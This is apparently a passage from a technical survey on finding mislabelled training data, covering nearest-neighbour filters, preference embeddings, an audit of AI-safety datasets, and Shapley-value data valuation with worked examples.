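Many label-error detectors train a model on the suspect data and look for labels that the model fits poorly. Confident learning compares the model's predicted probabilities with the recorded labels. TracIn measures how strongly training on an example changes the model's loss on that example. During training, CORES removes examples that look corrupted. All these methods can miss wrong labels that a large network has memorised, because the network then fits those labels well.

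Zhu and colleagues compared these detectors with SimiFeat on small images labelled by crowd workers. About 16% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The table gives F1 scores for finding the wrong labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. In the first two columns, the other detectors trained a network on the noisy labels, while SimiFeat used a network of the same design trained on the images without labels. In the last two columns, every method started from fixed features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

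| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORES | 65.0 | 3.5 | 83.2 | 38.5 |
| Confident learning | 55.9 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| TracIn | 55.0 | 61.8 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Deep k-NN | 56.2 | 57.4 | 83.0 | 72.3 |
| SimiFeat, voting | 82.3 | 73.2 | 87.4 | 76.3 |
| SimiFeat, ranking | 83.3 | 74.7 | 87.5 | 79.2 |

SimiFeat leads by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 when the other methods learn their features from noisy labels. When all methods use the same features, its lead shrinks to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from embeddings learned without the noisy labels, rather than from the neighbour vote. The ranking version beat the voting version by at most 3 points on these human errors.

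The results on artificial noise were more mixed. CORES did better than SimiFeat when 60% of the CIFAR-100 labels were flipped at random, but it found almost none of the wrong labels when each class was confused with one other class. The deep k-NN scores come from a reimplementation, since Bahri and colleagues' detailed code wasn't public.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the ranking version with embeddings of different quality. For each one, they measured how often all of an example's neighbours belonged to its true class. With CLIP features, this was true of 64% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the F1 score on human errors was 87. On CIFAR-100 it was true of only 20%, but the score was still 79. The filter can therefore work even when SimiFeat's assumption does not strictly hold, because the vote can still give the right class when a few neighbours belong to other classes, especially if they are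 spread across several.

Neighbours with the same labelling errors would mislead a filter, however good its embedding. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined the labels of 400,000 scanned documents, where nobody had clearly defined the boundaries between categories. Wrong labels were frequent and followed the same mistaken convention, so a model trained on them learned that convention and became confident in it. The paper concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

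### Topic is not preference

A filter for single ratings should embed the prompt and response together. "Yes, that's safe" is a good answer to a question about reheating soup and a terrible one to a question about mixing bleach and ammonia. Even then, general-purpose embeddings tend to group texts by subject and wording, while the filter depends on texts being grouped by quality.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether embeddings track opinion or wording, using people's statements on political questions. A language model rewrote each statement twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. One participant wanted something to be legal and religion kept out of politics, and would presumably reject a near-copy that replaced "legal" with "illegal". Yet one standard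 embedding gave that near-copy a similarity of 0.87 to the original, and the reworded version that kept the opinion 0.82.

Across 875 such tests, the widely used encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 put the agreeing statement closer 8.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests were deliberately hard. Ordinary data are easier because people who share an opinion often share vocabulary too. On real statements, the same encoder ranked the one a participant preferred as closer 57.8% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing.

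The paper's first remedy is to train the encoder on artificial examples of the same kind, so that it pays less attention to wording. This raised all-mpnet-base-v2 from 8.2% to 27.4% on the hard tests and a larger encoder, sentence-T5-XL, from 48.3% to 80.0%. The second remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and learns a projection, a simple formula that reduces the encoder's long list of numbers to 20 that track people's votes on one topic. With sentence-T5-XL, the projection scored 81.1% on the hard tests and 77.6% on real statements. It overtook the retrained encoder with about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic.

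The projection looks like the more practical choice for label cleaning, because a trusted set of a few hundred examples could supply the comparisons. This is a guess, since Blair and colleagues studied which opinions people agree with, not which chatbot replies they rate highly. Learning the projection from the noisy labels would bring back some of the risk of memorising errors, though less than with a whole network, because the projection has only 20 numbers.

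*AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for tools that assess label quality, warns that neighbour methods may mistake outliers for label noise. If a dataset contains only three questions in Welsh, most of each one's ten nearest neighbours will be about something else or in another language, so their vote has little to do with whether its label is right. A developer can set a maximum distance and leave an example unjudged when too few neighbours fall within it. Otherwise the filter may remove the unusual examples that a model has few other chances to learn from.

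### Preference pairs need features that change sign

For preference pairs, subtracting one response's embedding from the other's, as mentioned earlier, works better than two other simple ways of combining them. In the example below, the two numbers in each embedding stand for topic and clarity, and the clearer response is always better. Pairs P and Q are about routers, and R is about poems.

| Pair | First response | Second response | Better response | Average | First minus second |
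|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.2) | first | (0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.6) |
| Q | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.9) | second | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| R | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.1) | first | (0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0.6) |

If the filter averages the two responses, swapping them flips the label but doesn't change the average. P and Q therefore become close neighbours with opposite labels, although both labels are correct. In a large dataset where the responses are in random order, neighbours' labels would agree about half the time, so the filter would do no better than chance.

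Concatenating the two embeddings, which gives (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2) for P, doesn't solve the problem. P is 0.87 from Q and 1.14 from R, so its nearest neighbour still has the opposite label, because the shared topic affects the distance more than the order does.

The difference between the responses behaves correctly. Swapping them turns (0, 0.6) into (0, −0.6), so the features change sign at the same moment as the label changes. P and R now coincide and have the same label, while Q is on the opposite side. In general, the filter needs a set of features f with

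> f(second, first) = −f(first, second)

Many preference datasets store the chosen response first. Every pair then has the same label, "first is better", so no pair's label can differ from its neighbours' labels. Adding a mirror image of each pair, with the responses swapped and the label reversed, fixes this. An original pair is suspicious if most of its neighbours are mirror images, because this means annotators preferred the opposite kind of response in similar pairs. The filter should ignore the pair's own mirror image, which lies close by when the two responses are nearly identical.

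Subtraction also removes whatever the responses have in common, including most of the topic. P and R end up in the same place even though one is about routers and the other is about poems, and clarity may matter less in a poem. A sensible compromise is to find pairs with similar prompts first, then look among those for similar differences.

### An audit of eleven safety datasets

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most extensive test of a neighbour filter on feedback about language. Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied SimiFeat's ranking method to 11 datasets that people use to train models to be harmless. Cost was a reason to automate the work, since collecting ten judgements per comment for one of the sources, Civil Comments, had cost about two million dollars.

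Seven of the datasets contain the same two million online comments, labelled for seven kinds of offensiveness. The other four are built from conversations with AI systems: BeaverTails and SafeRLHF from Peking University, and Harmless and Red-Team from Anthropic. The researchers embedded each text with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that later scored 8.2% on the hard opinion tests. They estimated the flip rates from neighbouring labels, then flagged the lowest-scoring labels and replaced them.

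To see whether this helped, they trained BERT, a small language model, once on the original labels and once on the cleaned ones. The last two columns of the table give its F1 score for the comments and its accuracy for the conversations, measured only on test examples whose label the filter had left unchanged.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | BERT, original labels | BERT, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
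| Comments: toxicity | 4.8% | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Comments: severe toxicity | 5.4% | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Comments: obscene | 2.2% | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| Comments: sexually explicit | 2.4% | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| Comments: identity attack | 5.7% | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| Comments: insult | 4.4% | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Comments: threat | 4.0% | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 48.0 | 63.2 |
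| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 82.1 | 82.9 |

The widely quoted error rate of 6.16% is the simple average of the second column. It is the share of labels the filter changed, and people checked only a sample of those changes.

The two highest rates also reflect how the researchers prepared the data. Anthropic Harmless consists of pairs in which a rater chose the less harmful conversation. The researchers split each pair and labelled the chosen conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. The resulting labels were so uninformative that BERT did no better than chance. For Red-Team, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so a harmless request for help with "a plan" was labelled harmful. Without these two datasets, the average falls to about 4.5%.

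Some of the corrections are convincing, such as changing a BeaverTails label from unsafe to safe on a reply telling the user that they couldn't legally hack Amazon for free books. Others are doubtful. The filter changed a SafeRLHF label from unsafe to safe on an answer that spends several sentences explaining how vaccines might cause autism before it says there is no evidence for a link. In BeaverTails, it marked a description of lock-picking tools as unsafe but instructions for siphoning petrol as safe.

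The researchers also tested the filter on Anthropic's original pairs. They joined the two conversations into one text and used the label to record which was more harmful. The filter flagged 5.4% of the pairs, whereas a majority of the eight reward models in Yeh and colleagues' study contradicted 39% of the harmlessness labels. Neither figure is an error rate. One possible reason for the gap is that an embedding of two joined texts doesn't reliably change sign when their order is swapped, so the neighbours' labels would be weak evidence of whether a pair's label is correct.

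### What people found when they checked the flags

In the audit of the toxicity labels, people reviewed 1,000 comments that the filter had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't. They found 415 wrong labels among the flagged comments and 189 among the unflagged ones. Zhu and colleagues call this a hit rate of 69%, since 415 of the 604 errors were among the flagged comments.

That figure is misleading as an estimate of recall, because flagged comments made up half of the sample but only 4.8% of the dataset. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

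> 0.048 × 0.415 + 0.952 × 0.189 ≈ 0.20

If the reviewers were right, about 20% of the toxicity labels were wrong and the filter found only a tenth of them. Its precision of 41.5% needs no such correction, and means that most of the labels it flagged were correct.

The filter's errors were also mostly in one direction. It proposed changing 903 of the 1,000 flagged labels from non-toxic to toxic, and the reviewers agreed with only 342 of those changes. They agreed with 73 of the 97 changes from toxic to non-toxic. Accepting every change would have reduced the number of correct labels among the 1,000 from 585 to 415.

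A smaller check gave much better results. The researchers drew 200 examples from each of three datasets and had a person judge them with the help of ChatGPT's answers and explanations. Cleaning raised the share of correct labels from 91.0% to 95.3% for toxicity, from 89.3% to 95.9% for BeaverTails and from 91.5% to 96.6% for SafeRLHF.

The two toxicity results are hard to reconcile. The filter changed 4.8% of the labels, so a gain of 4.3 points would mean that nearly every change was right, rather than 41.5% of them. A random sample of 200 contains only about ten flagged comments, so the check based on 1,000 deserves more weight. The definition of "toxic" may explain part of the disagreement. The audit called a comment toxic if at least 30% of the original raters had, but a reviewer using their own judgement may apply a different standard.

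Based on the larger check, the filter would still save reviewers about half the work, because they would read an average of 2.4 flagged comments to find one wrong label, compared with five comments picked at random. The audit's own estimate is a 90% saving, but it covers only toxic comments labelled non-toxic and assumes that these make up 3% of the data.

How much cleaning improves the trained classifiers depends on the test labels. When each version of BERT was tested on labels treated the same way as its training labels, cleaning SafeRLHF raised accuracy from 86.0% to 91.4%. On the unchanged labels in the table, the gain was about one point. The second comparison is fairer, but it excludes every label the filter changed, so it can't show which model is right about those.

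The researchers also tested BERT on the 2,000 comments from the larger human check, using the reviewers' labels wherever these differed. Its F1 score was 47 when trained on the original toxicity labels and 54 when trained on the cleaned ones. F1 here gives credit for finding toxic comments but not for recognising harmless ones, so it could rise even though most of the filter's changes were wrong. On the 1,000 flagged comments, cleaning also raised the labels' own F1 score against the reviewers' judgements from 10 to 54, while the share of correct labels fell from 58.5% to 41.5%.

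## Scoring each training example by its Shapley value

A neighbour filter checks whether a label fits the labels of nearby examples, which is only indirect evidence that the label does harm. Data valuation directly measures how much each example helps or harms a model's performance. The simplest method, leave-one-out, trains one model on the whole dataset and another without the example, then takes the difference between their scores.

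Duplicates defeat this method. Suppose a tiny dataset has three examples, where A and B are copies of one correctly labelled reply and C is mislabelled. A developer trains a model on every possible combination and measures its accuracy on the trusted set:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| A alone, or B alone | 80% |
| A and B | 80% |
| C alone | 38% |
| C with either A or B | 62% |
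| All three | 62% |

Removing A from the full dataset leaves accuracy at 62% because its copy, B, is still there, so A gets a leave-one-out score of zero. B scores zero for the same reason. But removing both would lower accuracy to 38%.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. Applied to data, it adds the examples to the training set one at a time and credits each with the change in accuracy when it joins. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Three examples have six:

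| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +30 | 0 | −18 |
| A, C, B | +30 | 0 | −18 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +30 | −18 |
| B, C, A | 0 | +30 | −18 |
| C, A, B | +24 | 0 | −12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | +24 | −12 |
| **Average** | **+14** | **+14** | **−16** |

The two copies now share the credit equally, and the mislabelled example has a negative value. The values add up to 12 points, which is what the full dataset gains over guessing.

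The same calculation can run over subsets instead of orders. If v(S) is the score of a model trained on the subset S, known as the utility function, and there are N training examples, then

> value of i = (1/N) × sum over all S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (number of subsets without i that are as large as S)

This averages the gain within each size of subset, then averages over the sizes. A adds 30 points on its own, an average of 12 when it joins one other example (0 with B and 24 with C), and 0 when it joins both. The average of 30, 12 and 0 is again 14.

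### The conditions that single it out

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets four conditions:

- An example that never changes the score, whatever else is in the training data, gets zero.
- Two examples that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- If the score is a sum of two scores, each example's value is the sum of its values for the two.
- The values of all the examples add up to the total gain from the full dataset.

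Ghorbani and Zou (2019) list the first three conditions in *What is your data worth?* and argue that they fix the values up to a constant multiple. But leave-one-out also meets those three conditions. In the example above, it gives A and B the same score, as it should. Only the last condition rules it out, because its scores of 0, 0 and −18 don't add up to 12. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) include this last condition in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*.

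These conditions describe fair payment, and both papers were written with payment in mind. Jia and colleagues were building a market in which patients would receive a share of what a buyer paid for their medical records. Fairness matters less when cleaning labels, but the condition about sums greatly reduces the computation needed.

An example's Shapley value depends on the type of model, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A third copy of A would lower the values of the first two, and a different trusted set could change every value in the dataset.

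A low value doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres by how much their patients' data helped to predict colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They suggested that this was because age, the best predictor in the population as a whole, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in the Nottingham data.

### Sampling orders instead of trying them all

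Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data and scoring it, and a dataset of N examples has 2^N subsets. Twenty examples require about a million models, and 300 examples have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Ghorbani and Zou's method, Data Shapley, estimates the values from a random sample of orders:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
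2. Add them one at a time, retraining the model after each and recording the change in its score.
3. Stop retraining once the score is close to that of the full dataset, and credit the remaining examples with zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each example's credits.

Stopping early saves time because an extra example usually matters less to a large training set than to a small one.

The method was tested on three datasets with some wrong labels, using a different type of model for each. Checking examples from the lowest Shapley value upwards found the wrong labels with fewer checks than leave-one-out needed. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but was about as good as random checking with the other two models. In a separate test on medical records, removing the lowest-valued patients from the training data improved the model's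 predictions.

Sampling is still expensive. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives the number of orders m that is enough to estimate one example's value to within ε, except with probability δ:

> m ≥ r² × log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here r is the range of possible credits. If one step could raise or lower accuracy by up to 100 points, r is 2, and keeping the error to at most one point with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 orders. For 1,000 examples, that could mean 74 million training runs. Real credits are usually far smaller than the formula allows for, so fewer orders may be enough. But an error of one point is large compared with the values themselves, since 1,000 values that add up to at most 100 points average at most a tenth of a point each.

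### The shortcut for nearest-neighbour predictors

Jia and colleagues found that this retraining is unnecessary if the model is a k-NN predictor, which has no training phase. It stores the examples and predicts by a vote among the nearest ones. The exact Shapley values for this predictor are called KNN-Shapley.

Take one trusted example and sort the N training examples by their distance from it, so that example 1 is the nearest and example N the farthest. Let c_i be 1 if example i has the same label as the trusted example and 0 if it doesn't. With K votes available, the predictor's score on a subset S is

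> v(S) = (number of matching labels among the K examples in S nearest to the trusted example) / K

The farthest example gets a vote only if fewer than K others have joined before it. In a random order it is equally likely to take any of the N positions, so this happens with probability K/N. When it does get a vote, it adds c_N/K to the score, so its value is (K/N)(c_N/K) = c_N/N.

For the rest, compare two examples that are next to each other in the sorted list, i and i+1. The difference between their values is the average, over all sets S of other examples, of v(S with i) − v(S with i+1). The average gives each size of S equal weight. Two cases are possible:

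- If S contains at least K examples nearer than i, neither i nor i+1 gets a vote, and the difference is zero.
- If S contains fewer than K of them, whichever one joins gets a vote. If all K votes are already taken, it displaces the same example either way. The difference is therefore (c_i − c_{i+1})/K.

We still need the probability that S contains fewer than K of the i−1 nearer examples. One way to draw S is to write each of the other examples on a card, shuffle these cards together with a blank one, and let S be the examples above the blank. This makes every size of S equally likely, as required. The blank is also equally likely to fall into any of the i gaps before, between and after the nearer examples, so the number of nearer examples in S is equally likely to be any number from 0 to i−1. Of these i possible numbers, min(K, i) are less than K, so the probability is min(K, i)/i.

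Jia and colleagues arrive at the same fraction through an identity for binomial coefficients. The whole calculation is

> s_N = c_N / N
>
> s_i = s_{i+1} + (c_i − c_{i+1})/K × min(K, i)/i

It starts with the farthest example and works inwards. Suppose there are four training examples and two votes, and the labels match, differ, match and match, from nearest to farthest:

| Example | Label matches? | Calculation | Value |
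|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (farthest) | yes | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | yes | 0.25 + (1 − 1)/2 × 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | no | 0.25 + (0 − 1)/2 × 2/2 | −0.25 |
| 1 (nearest) | yes | −0.25 + (1 − 0)/2 × 1/1 | 0.25 |

The values add up to 0.5. This is the predictor's score on the full dataset, since one of the two nearest examples has the right label.

Under the formula, changing example i's label from a mismatch to a match raises its own value by 1/K if it is among the K nearest, and by 1/i otherwise. The gain would be 0.5 for example 2, but only 0.001 for the thousandth-nearest example in a large dataset. An example's value therefore depends mostly on trusted examples close to it. KNN-Shapley is in effect another neighbour filter, but it compares each label with nearby trusted labels instead of other noisy ones.

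### Cost, and averaging over the trusted set

Sorting N distances takes about N log N steps, and the recursion then needs one pass through the list. With 10,000 training examples and 200 trusted ones, the sorting takes about 27 million comparisons in total, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on datasets of up to ten million examples. They also proved that, if K is at most 100, a program can set the values of the hundredth-nearest example and all farther ones to zero, and start the recursion there, without changing any value by more than 0.01. The program can then look up the nearest examples without sorting the rest.

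When the trusted set has many examples, a training example's Shapley value is the average of its values computed on each trusted example separately. This follows from the condition about sums, because the predictor's overall score is the average of its scores on the individual trusted examples.

Suppose the trusted example above was a reply with a thumbs up, so training example 2 has a thumbs down and the other three have a thumbs up. A second trusted reply has a thumbs down, and its nearest training examples are 2, 4, 1 and 3, in that order. Only example 2 matches, so it gets 0.5 and the others get 0. Each of the four examples then averages 0.125 over the two trusted replies. Example 2 looked harmful for the first reply but was useful for the second, and two trusted replies are too few to decide whether its label is wrong. An error in the trusted set would similarly lower the values of correctly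 labelled examples nearby.

The values measure usefulness to a k-NN predictor, not to the reward model or language model that the developer wants to train. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) partly defends this by arguing that a k-NN predictor approaches the best possible predictor with enough data, and that developers often train only the last layer of a model on top of fixed embeddings anyway. The embedding has to meet the same requirements as in any other neighbour filter. Researchers have also developed a pairwise version for noisy user ratings and ways to value data through a language model.

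### Dividing by the votes actually cast

Jia and colleagues' score divides by K even if the subset has fewer than K examples. With K = 5, a subset of one example with the right label scores 0.2, although its only vote is correct. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) divide by the number of votes cast and give an empty dataset the score of a random guess. They call the result soft-label KNN-Shapley.

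In the four-example calculation, this changes the values to 0.17, −0.50, 0.17 and 0.17, which makes the wrong label stand out more. The values add up to zero because a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing between two labels.

The correction barely improves detection of mislabelled examples. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of each. The largest rise in F1 was from 0.685 to 0.70, and F1 did not change on several datasets. F1 varied much more between datasets, from 0.86 on handwritten digits to 0.18 on CIFAR-10. Flagging a tenth of the examples at random would have scored 0.10.

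### Limiting or weighting the neighbours by distance

Ordinary KNN-Shapley always counts the votes of the K nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so it has the same trouble with outliers as other neighbour filters. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* instead counts the vote of every training example within a maximum distance. It needs no sorting and ran about 30% faster on large datasets.

The threshold version is mainly designed to protect privacy. Data contributors who see their own values can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record is in the dataset. The threshold version's values depend on just three counts, and adding random noise to those counts protects contributors while keeping the ranking usable.

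In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) keep K neighbours but give nearer ones more weight. A correctly labelled example that is among the K nearest but fairly far away then loses less value for having a different label. Jia and colleagues had found an exact method for weighted votes, but its running time grew as N^K. With K = 5, it was estimated to take over a thousand hours for 100 examples. The newer method rounds the weights to eight levels and scores only whether the winning label is right. Its running time grows as N², or as N^1.5 with a close approximation.

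Both studies flipped 10% of the labels at random and set K to 5. The table gives AUROC for some of the datasets they share. AG News and DBpedia are text datasets.

| Dataset | KNN-Shapley, threshold study | Threshold version | Data Shapley | KNN-Shapley, weighted study | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Credit card | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
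| Phoneme | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Pol | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.96 | not run | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not run | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AG News | 0.97 | 0.96 | not run | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| DBpedia | 0.99 | 0.98 | not run | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The threshold version detects flipped labels about as well as the original. Weighting helps more. It raised the average AUROC across the 13 datasets in that study from 0.77 to 0.86 and made the results less sensitive to the choice of K.

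But unweighted KNN-Shapley scored 0.97 on Fraud in one study and 0.56 in the other, with the same noise rate and K. That gap is larger than any improvement from weighting. The threshold study measured distance by cosine similarity and the weighted study used straight-line distance, which may explain the gap. Since the set-up can matter more than the choice of variant, developers should compare the variants on their own trusted set.

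The text results look excellent, but AG News and DBpedia sort texts by subject, which suits general-purpose embeddings. Neither study tested labels for helpfulness.

### Why a predictor with no training beat retraining

KNN-Shapley outperformed Data Shapley on all nine datasets where the threshold study ran both. Its AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.50 for Data Shapley, which is the same as guessing. This seems hard to reconcile with Ghorbani and Zou's results, where Data Shapley found wrong labels quickly.

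KNN-Shapley was a better guide to flipped labels than Data Shapley, even though it replaces the intended model with a crude nearest-neighbour predictor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in Data Shapley's estimates, not to the Shapley value itself. Data Shapley samples only some of the possible orders of the training examples, and retraining a model on the same data can give a slightly different score each time. Both kinds of randomness can hide the small contribution of one example. KNN-Shapley avoids them because it computes exact values for its predictor.

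Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024), in *LossVal*, compared ten existing valuation methods with one of their own. They scrambled between 5% and 20% of the labels in six classification datasets and repeated each experiment 15 times. These are the average F1 scores for six of the methods:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| LossVal, 30 passes through the data | 0.544 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.355 |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 |
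| Data Shapley | 0.212 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.212 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.173 |

KNN-Shapley was the best of the ten existing methods, and the researchers had no stake in its success. Data Shapley did very poorly. Flagging every example would give an average F1 of about 0.22 at these noise rates. The retraining methods may have been at some disadvantage because they used a small neural network trained with only five passes through the data. Data-OOB, which compares models trained on different random samples, did better with a simpler model.

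LossVal learns a weight for each example while the model trains, and low weights mark suspicious examples. It also scored highest on datasets with numerical labels, which are more like ratings from 1 to 5, with 0.46 against 0.15 for KNN-Shapley. Its weights don't show how much an example changes the model's performance, but finding wrong labels doesn't require that. No method was best on every test, and LAVA was better than LossVal at finding examples with corrupted inputs.

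### Positive values for harmful examples

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, show that removing only the examples with values below zero is a poor cutoff, because many harmful examples have positive values. They call this value inflation.

Their main example is SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. KNN-Shapley gave negative values to 1,452 of 10,000 training examples, and removing these raised a k-NN predictor's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. The researchers also divided the data into 20 groups by value and removed one group at a time. Removing some groups with positive values, which held 4,548 examples in total, also improved accuracy. Removing these as well as the negative-valued examples raised accuracy to 89.8%. Part of this second gain comes from how the researchers chose the groups, since they picked those whose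 removal had improved accuracy.

The four-example calculation above shows where the inflation comes from. Example 4 is the farthest away and has no vote when all four examples are present, yet its value is 0.25, the same as the nearest example's. All its credit comes from subsets with fewer than two other examples, where any example with the right label votes. Nobody would train a model on so little of the data. The recursion then passes this credit to the nearer examples, because each value starts from the one before it.

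Yang and colleagues' calibrated KNN-Shapley sets the values of the T farthest examples to zero and starts the recursion at the next-farthest example. With T = 2, the four values become 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Across nine datasets, their measure of how often harmful examples are rated beneficial fell from an average of 0.56 to 0.10. The soft-label version scored 0.42 and the threshold version 0.31.

Calibration mostly changes which training examples have values below zero. For any one trusted example, it shifts the values of all the nearer training examples by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. It should therefore matter most to a developer who removes every example below zero, and less to one who uses an estimated noise rate to decide how many of the lowest-valued examples to review.

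The threshold version shows how much the cutoff matters. It ranked flipped labels well in the study that introduced it. But when Yang and colleagues used its default settings and removed every example with a negative value, average accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.3% on the eight datasets where it produced usable values. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96% to 66%.

"Harmful" here means harmful to a k-NN predictor. It is implausible that 6,000 of the 10,000 SST-2 labels are wrong. Many of those sentences probably have the right label but lie close to sentences with the opposite label, because the embedding doesn't cleanly separate good reviews from bad ones. Deleting them may help the k-NN predictor but deprive a stronger model of useful data.

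### Choosing the best subset is a harder problem

Shapley values can help find bad examples, but many papers also use them to choose good ones, by keeping the examples with the highest values. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) investigate why this sometimes works well and sometimes does no better than picking at random.

Their argument starts from two scenarios with the same Shapley values. Suppose a trusted set covers cooking, travel and computers equally, and a developer can buy two of three batches of ratings. In scenario X, each batch covers one topic. In scenario Y, batches 1 and 2 both cover cooking and travel, while batch 3 covers computers. The table shows the share of the trusted set that a model gets right.

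| Batches used | Scenario X | Scenario Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 with either 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every batch has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. In X, any pair of batches is as good as any other. In Y, the developer needs batch 3 for a perfect score, but the values don't show this. The Shapley calculation splits the credit for the topics that batches 1 and 2 both cover, and a single number per batch can't show that they overlap.

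A utility function scores each of the 2^N − 1 non-empty subsets of N training examples, and the Shapley calculation reduces these scores to N values, one per example. Wang and colleagues prove that for any set of Shapley values and any two different subsets, one utility function with those values scores the first subset at least as high as the second, and another scores the second higher.

So no rule can reliably pick the better of two subsets from the values alone. A rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first subset is at least as good, plus its worst-case chance of being right when the second is better, can't exceed 1, and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The same limit applies to leave-one-out and to Data Banzhaf, a relative of the Shapley value that averages over subsets differently.

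This result covers every conceivable utility function, including many that no real model would produce, so it doesn't mean that selection by Shapley value usually fails. It means that success depends on the data and the model. Wang and colleagues identify one type of utility function for which it always succeeds:

> v(S) = f(w₀ + sum of the weights w_i of the examples in S)

Here f is any increasing function. Each example's weight doesn't depend on the other examples, so the best subset of any size consists of the examples with the largest weights, and the Shapley values rank them correctly. Some standard predictors fit this form when they are scored on whether they get one trusted example right. Scenario Y doesn't fit it, because batch 2 adds a lot on its own but nothing once batch 1 is present.

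For other models, the paper suggests fitting a function of this form to the subset scores already produced when estimating Data Shapley, then checking how closely it matches them. In the experiments, a close fit went with good selection, while the outcome was hard to predict when the fit was poor. The check worked best for comparing versions of the same dataset with different amounts of noise, and the paper expresses less confidence that it can compare datasets from different fields.

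### Why bad labels are easier to find

Finding bad labels requires a weaker condition. Suppose the dataset consists of clean and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the training data. By the rule that gave the KNN-Shapley recursion, the difference between a clean example's value and a bad one's is an average of the score changes from such replacements. None of these changes is negative, so no clean example can have a lower value than a bad one. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the dataset has k clean examples, keeping the k highest-valued examples gives the best subset of that size.

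Overlap among the clean examples doesn't matter when looking for wrong labels, because the developer only has to separate useful examples from damaging ones and can keep all the useful ones, including duplicates. Shapley values fail in scenario Y because the developer there has to choose between useful batches that partly duplicate each other.

The paper's experiments fit this explanation. With no flipped labels, a logistic regression model trained on the examples that Data Shapley ranked highest performed about as well as one trained on randomly chosen examples. When many labels were flipped, training on the selected examples matched or beat training on the best of 50,000 random subsets. The researchers trained 40,000 models per experiment to compute the values, far more than most developers could train if the models were larger than logistic regression. They also measured performance on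 the same data they had used to compute the values, which favours the method.

All these detection tests used artificial errors spread randomly over the dataset. Human errors are more common on difficult examples, where the condition is less likely to hold. A correct label on a borderline reply can get a lower value than a wrong label on an unusual topic, because the correct label can mislead the predictor about similar replies with the opposite label, while the wrong one does no measurable harm if the trusted set has nothing like it.

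## Cleaning chatbot users' ratings step by step

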